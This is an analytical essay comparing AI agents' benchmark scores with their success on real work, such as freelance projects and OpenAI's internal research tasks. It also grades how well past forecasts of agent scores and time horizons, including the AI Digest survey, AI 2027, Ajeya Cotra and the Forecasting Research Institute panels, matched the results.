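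GDPval covers many more jobs. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on a real piece of work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared the model's version with a professional's without knowing which was which. The usual score is the share of tasks on which they rated the model's work at least as good as the professional's, so a model whose work is indistinguishable from a professional's should score at least 50%.

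Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace* that GPT-4o scored 13.7%, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, released little more than a year later, scored just over 40%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes it as very close to human experts in nearly every sector.

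A month later, the Remote Labor Index produced a very different result. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, including architecture, animation, audio and web apps. Human evaluators compare an agent's finished project with the professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%.

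Both suites use real work and human judges, but GDPval gives the model a clear request and the relevant files, and asks for something like a document or a spreadsheet. OpenAI acknowledged that real tasks are seldom so clearly defined. Transformer reports that models did worse in jobs that depend on working out what a client wants or building relationships over time. A freelance project often requires a long series of steps in specialised software, and one bad part can make the result worthless to the client.

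The best score on the Remote Labor Index has since risen to about six times the launch figure, though the newer models also had better scaffolds. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 could replace the freelancer in only one project in twelve, even though it scored above 80% on both SWE-bench Verified and the repaired OSWorld.

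The newest GDPval results are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, which has longer projects from fields such as consulting and design. OpenAI keeps v2 internal, so outsiders can't check the gain, and v2 scores aren't comparable with scores on the original GDPval.

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tasks from its own work, and neither met the standard it sets for employees. Epoch's staff research and write about AI, so the result may not apply to routine office work. The result also depends on one employer's view of good work, as did METR's recent tests of judgement.

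### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

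Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and authors may judge other people's work on their own question harshly. Still, the agents could build and run the experiments but did not produce research that specialists accepted, and a single score would combine these two abilities.

### Success on every attempt

An agent that sometimes fails a task it has passed before is hard to rely on, but average scores hide this inconsistency. τ-bench, the customer-service test, was an early attempt to measure it. GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all eight of eight attempts. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have passed only about 2% of them eight times in a row, so it was dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others.

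OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62.5% on AA-AnalystAgent when a question counts only if all five attempts are correct. Its one-attempt score could be as low as 62.5%, if it always gets the same questions right, or as high as 91%, if it has the same chance of answering each question correctly ($0.91^5 \approx 0.625$). For someone who needs the same kind of report every week, a model that always gets the same questions right is easier to work with, because the user can learn which questions those are.

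*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently agents perform across runs, as well as other qualities such as how well they handle small changes to a task. In its tests of 14 models on two suites, recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. That would help explain why people are willing to hand over less work to agents than average scores would suggest.

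### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI has a large record of real tasks, because its researchers use agents all day. According to its September 2026 report, an AI classifier judges how these tasks turned out, and the company groups them by the estimated time a person would need. The reported success rate excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

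In the September data, a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's November update therefore reports tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Rates differ widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows are broad categories that may include narrower ones.

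| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

Agents' test scores rose first in software, yet the programming tasks here are near the bottom. Code that serves models to users has to fit into a large private system and probably has to be fast as well as correct, unlike a short SWE-bench fix with ready-made tests.

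OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, for example, their overall rate is 36% when researchers delegate one monitoring task for every four serving-code tasks. It rises to 52% when researchers delegate equal numbers, although no agent has improved. Researchers may instead have given better agents harder work, in which case the rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress.

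Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. But researchers also complained that output was often low-quality and needed close checking, and that agents were poor at judging which research is worth doing. Staff who worked on the early training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

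### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Google published a similar chart, for a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Naam compares these internal records with METR's scale and calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

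To predict horizons from benchmark scores, he uses a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted horizon is 33 times as long as the real one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which implies predictions of roughly nine hours and six hours.

Naam's comparison is useful, but part of the gap comes from his use of nine-hour and six-hour horizons that nobody measured. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Newer models would presumably do better, so the ratio is probably higher than 15, but 33 is an extrapolation. Analysts also disagree about METR's 80% horizons by up to a factor of ten.

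METR and OpenAI may also base their task times on different people. METR uses people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long an insider would take, the same task counts as much shorter on its scale. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times as fast, but points out that his gaps are larger than that. Dividing them by ten leaves gaps of 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, or about two doublings. If OpenAI's estimates instead describe an average engineer, most of the 33-fold gap remains.

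The tasks also differ. Lee notes that office work is often tied to other tasks and that its goal can change along the way. METR's tasks are self-contained, and no one interrupts the agent. In real work, a researcher may step in as soon as an agent takes a wrong turn, so the agent can't get credit for finishing alone, even if it would have noticed the mistake. But researchers also choose what to delegate, and they probably keep back many tasks they expect agents to fail, which makes the internal success rates higher than they would be on a random sample of the work.

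These objections narrow the 33-fold gap but don't close it. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same slope as GPT-5, METR's curve predicts that it would pass about 90% of three-hour tasks and 83% of six-hour tasks. In the groups of real tasks closest to those lengths, OpenAI's agents completed 46% and 35%. They succeeded about half as often as the test implied, much like the patches in the merge study.

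### Level and growth

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. He writes that the length of task OpenAI's agents can do with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's two pairs of figures allow a rough check. For the table, the two groups of tasks were assumed to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. A curve of the type METR uses was then drawn through the two success rates for each month.

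| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam reached the same 80% estimate for October by a different method. The growth estimate at 80% is weaker than the one at 50%, because it extends a line through only two points to tasks much shorter than either. Noise in the estimated task times would also flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. The 50% figures, which lie closer to the data, imply that horizons grew 2.6 times in seven months, compared with 3.9 times if they double every 3.6 months, as in METR's November update.

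So real progress at OpenAI was somewhat slower than progress on METR's tests at 50% success, and perhaps much slower at 80%. A slower rise in dependable work would fit the reliability study. But changes in what researchers delegate could explain a good part of the difference in either direction, and the data cover only seven months at one company.

Other evidence on growth is mixed. The merge study found a slower rise that disappeared in some subsets. GDPval scores roughly tripled in little more than a year, and the best Remote Labor Index score rose sixfold from a very low start. METR judged that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. That measure comes from benchmarks, so it can't show whether real work sped up as much.

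The evidence for a gap in level between test scores and real work is much stronger. The gap appears whether maintainers, clients, employers or researchers judge the work, and in models from 2024 to late 2026. How much it matters depends on how fast horizons on real work grow. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks is 2.2 hours, about 18 times shorter than the working week measured for Astra on METR's tasks. That is a little over four doublings, so agents would close the gap in about 21 months if real horizons double every five months. At 80% success, Naam's factor of 33 is five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's latest pace and nearly eight years at the 19-month doubling time in the table.

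## How forecasts of agent scores fared

The record of past forecasts helps in judging estimates of when agents will do as well in real work as they do on tests. Since late 2024, several groups have predicted specific agent scores for specific dates. Some predictions were too high, others were too low, and a few are hard to compare with the results because the test changed so much.

### How to grade a forecast

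Forecasters usually give a median, the value they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below. The simplest way to grade a forecast is to measure how far its median was from the result. Percentage points work well for scores out of 100. For time horizons, a ratio or a number of doublings is better, because an error of ten hours is large if the true horizon is two hours and small if it is 100 hours.

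Many forecasters also give a range. A range meant to contain the result 80% of the time should miss on about one question in five, so a single miss proves little. A forecaster with perfectly calibrated 80% ranges will still miss at least one of four unrelated questions 59% of the time ($1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$).

A forecast of how scores will change over time can also be graded on pace. If the forecast was for a score to reach 70% in six months and it took ten, progress was 0.6 times as fast as predicted.

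All three grades depend on the test staying the same. When METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the first task set, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6, so a forecast of three hours would have been too high on the old tasks and too low on the new ones. A suite that can no longer measure a model precisely may give only a lower bound, like the "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, or a set of incompatible values, like the three that METR (2026) gave for GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers to questions about the longest horizon on METR's chart also depend on which models METR has had time to test.

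### The AI Digest survey of December 2024

In December 2024 the AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, asked its readers to predict the best scores on several tests at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people took part. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most experts.

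Cybench, one of the tests, has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The last column shows how many of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result. Only 127 to 149 people gave a usable range, depending on the question.

| Suite | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Error of the median | Ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high | 87% |
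| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low | 86% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 70% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | 87% |

On average, the 80% ranges contained the result 82% of the time. That is good, but everyone who answered a question was predicting the same event, so the table contains four tests of the group's judgement rather than several hundred.

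Many respondents expected companies to train their models specifically for SWE-bench Verified, and thought scores would soon level off near 90%. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores stopped at 81%. It doubted that faulty tasks were the reason, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 put the share at 16% or more, so the test itself probably caused part of the forecasters' error. Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, so models reached the predicted score about four months late.

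The Cybench forecast had the largest error of the four, at 20 points. Some respondents had argued that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because these would draw attention to the models' dangers, but Anthropic reported them. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in Anthropic's version of the test, so the error amounts to about eight tasks.

The OSWorld error is harder to interpret. Epoch AI put the best score at 66.3% when it first graded the survey and later updated the figure to 72.6%. Respondents were also predicting scores on the original test, before XLANG Lab repaired it in July 2025. The repairs probably explain at least some of the gap between 60% and 72.6%.

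The RE-Bench forecast nearly matched the result, but that result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low. A few respondents predicted averages above 1.82, the highest possible score according to the survey's notes.

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the highest known score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* found that people who answered afterward generally predicted higher scores. The medians therefore combine forecasts made before and after the announcement.

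Respondents' long-term views did not help much with these one-year questions. Those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 did slightly worse on the research-related tests than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Among 413 respondents, three AI Futures Project staff ranked 10th (Jonas Vollmer), 16th (Thomas Larsen) and 41st (Daniel Kokotajlo), according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. All three expect rapid progress, and each did worst on a question where he had predicted faster gains than occurred. They did well on Cybench, where most people's forecasts were too low.

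Metaculus, a site where volunteers make and compare forecasts, hosted versions of the same questions. In early 2025 its forecasts for the end of the year were 77.3% on SWE-bench Verified, 52.3% on OSWorld and 62.3% on Cybench. Judged by the survey's results, these were too low by about 4, 20 and 20 points respectively. Only three or four people had answered each question, so these forecasts are weak evidence about how well Metaculus predicts agent scores.

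### AI 2027's predictions for 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and create superintelligent systems during 2027. The scenario gives dates and numbers without ranges. Its writers thought progress would probably be somewhat slower, so it shouldn't count as their median forecast.

| Measure and date | Prediction | Result | Direction |
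|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | Too high |
| OSWorld, mid-2025 | 65% | About 61% in July, on the repaired version | Slightly too high |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | About 4 hours, on the published graph | 32 minutes (OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, TH1.0) | Far too high |

How far SWE-bench scores fell short of the 85% predicted in AI 2027 depends on the starting score. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) starts from 72%, so the predicted gain was 13 points and the best model gained 2.5, about a fifth of that. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at the time of publication at about 64%, so the best model gained 10.5 of the predicted 21 points, or half. The scenario predicted 85% after about five months, and Anthropic's models took about a year to reach it, roughly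 0.4 times the predicted pace.

*Checking in on AI-2027* argued that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September. That seems fair for OSWorld, where an agent built on GPT-5 passed the predicted score, although it ran on the repaired tasks and chose among ten attempts at each. It is wrong for SWE-bench Verified, where scores stayed below the predicted 85% until 2026.

The AI Futures Project later found that the published graph of its time-horizon prediction did not match its own model. The curve on the graph bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale and reaches about four hours at the end of 2025, which is 7.5 times the best result METR had measured, 32 minutes. The 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027.

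The fairer grade for the forecast is 0.66, because readers in April 2025 saw only the published curve. The 1.04 shows that the underlying model was not badly wrong about 2025, but the AI Futures Project chose that run for comparison after the fact. It also adjusted the calculation for METR's new task set, because METR no longer uses the tasks that the original forecast covered.

The group graded 15 predictions, including some about computing power, revenue and company valuations. It estimated that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The simple average of the grades was 75%, and the median was 84%. But seven of the predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged the grades within each category before combining the categories. It later raised its overall estimate to about 75%, as of July 2026.

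If events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid change it places in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The grade therefore affects how much time people think they have, and it depends noticeably on how one weights a short list of predictions.

At the scenario's pace, the 80% horizon would be about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026, according to AI Futures Project's central value. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon in METR's November update was about one working week, or 40 hours. If Astra's success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours, roughly four doublings short of 120. Astra's actual slope could be different, but even an extremely steep one would leave its 80% horizon below 40 hours.

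### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey, although her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark. In January 2026 she predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest 50% time horizon METR had reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

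She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and set her median a little above the long-run trend. Each of her numbers implies a doubling time, counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in late November 2025:

| Forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Doublings needed | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 15 hours | 1.6 | 245 days |
| Median | 24 hours | 2.3 | 174 days |
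| 80th percentile | 40 hours | 3.1 | 132 days |
| New guess, March 2026 | Over 100 hours | More than 4.4 | Under 92 days |

Cotra's median forecast was close to the trend METR had then measured for models since 2023, a doubling every 165 days. Two weeks later METR released a new task set, which shortened the doubling time for the same trend to 131 days. Cotra had treated that pace as fairly optimistic, with a one-in-five chance of something faster, but it became METR's central estimate for those years. Her extrapolation was mostly correct for the data available to her, which METR then revised.

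Then, in February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours. One more doubling in nearly 11 months would be enough to reach 24 hours by the end of December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too low.

Because the 12-hour estimate was so uncertain, she also considered other evidence. She counted 19 software tasks in the suite estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. She found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

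By late November 2026, her January forecast looked better than she had expected in March. If the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra means 40 hours, her January median of 24 hours was too low by 0.7 doublings, and the result was at the upper edge of her January range. Her March guess of at least 100 hours would be too high by at least 1.3 doublings. Measured in doublings, the January median will be the closer forecast if the year's longest horizon stays below about 49 hours, which is halfway between 24 and 100 on a logarithmic scale.

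The year was not over, and METR's published horizons may leave out newer models. METR also measured Astra on a third set of tasks, which Cotra had not used for either forecast. In January she had written that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to pin down, and the 40 hours was her guess at what it would "really" be.

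In March she also questioned whether horizons of several weeks mean much, because people can usually split large projects into smaller pieces. A year-long software project may be more like a set of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an agent that could do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and forecasts of a one-year horizon would be hard to grade.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

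The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have predicted accurately in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The record at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours.

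The median forecasts for the longest horizon of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two. Later models could only raise the result, unless METR revised its numbers.

A rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 between 20 April and the end of the year means one doubling every 216 days, almost exactly METR's original seven-month doubling time. Even at that pace, a start of 3.1 hours in May would lead to about 6.7 hours by the end of December, twice the panel's medians. The forecasters seem to have guessed the pace reasonably well but started from a figure that was about to become outdated.

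The panel also estimated when a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. If Astra's 80% horizon is near seven hours, agents were close to that level in 2026, but the seven-hour figure is calculated from GPT-5's slope, not measured.

In an earlier survey round, in late 2025, experts forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

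A reader of that article pointed out that the hard subset had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by about three. They still underestimated progress, but "33% against 14%" makes the error look more precisely measured than it was. The test also covers only part of what an agent does, because it asks models to write programs for set problems.

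An earlier paper from the institute, published in 2025, found that both experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which are benchmarks of maths, exam and reading questions.

### Which way forecasters erred

Expert panels' forecasts have so far been too low on every test of AI ability described here. AI 2027, which predicted the fastest progress, was too high on SWE-bench Verified and on its published horizon curve, and about right or slightly early on OSWorld. The AI Digest respondents, who were more optimistic than most experts, fell in between, with forecasts that were too high on one suite, too low on two and nearly right on the fourth. This pattern is consistent with people's general expectations about AI pushing their forecasts up or down.

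Cotra's record fits less well. Her forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high, her January forecast for 2026 looks somewhat too low, and her March guess may prove too high. Similarly, at the end of 2025 members of the AI Futures Project expected slower progress towards advanced AI than they had at the start of the year, but the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that agents' coding ability had grown faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months. Both seem to have revised their forecasts in response to one surprise shortly before another in the opposite direction.

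There are too few cases to choose between these explanations. The forecasts cover about eight results on agent and programming tests, all from 2025 and 2026, and many of the results depend on the same models. Claude Opus 4.5 set the end-of-2025 results for both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. If Anthropic had released it in January 2026 instead of November 2025, both results would have been lower, and the AI Digest median would have been further above the SWE-bench result and closer to the Cybench one. The 50% and 80% horizons for 2026 also come from the same runs. There are probably three or four independent cases.

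Forecasts of AI's effects outside the tests have also erred in both directions. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained it, the worst result in the survey. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, the true level at the end of 2024, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. AI 2027 came closer with its forecast for OpenAI alone, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. The AI Digest respondents guessed too high on public concern. In later polls, the share of Americans who named technology as the country's top problem was about a third of what they had expected.

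Forecasts of how much AI speeds up research changed direction within a year. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged this effect to be behind AI 2027's schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the effect in early 2025. In November, after METR's study at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

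The 1.7 is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, with a total speed-up of 1.3 and four-fifths of the gain due to AI, the effect would be about 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. Lifland's group concluded that its forecasts had been too slow, while Naam, who also relies on evidence from inside AI companies, thinks such forecasts have been too fast.
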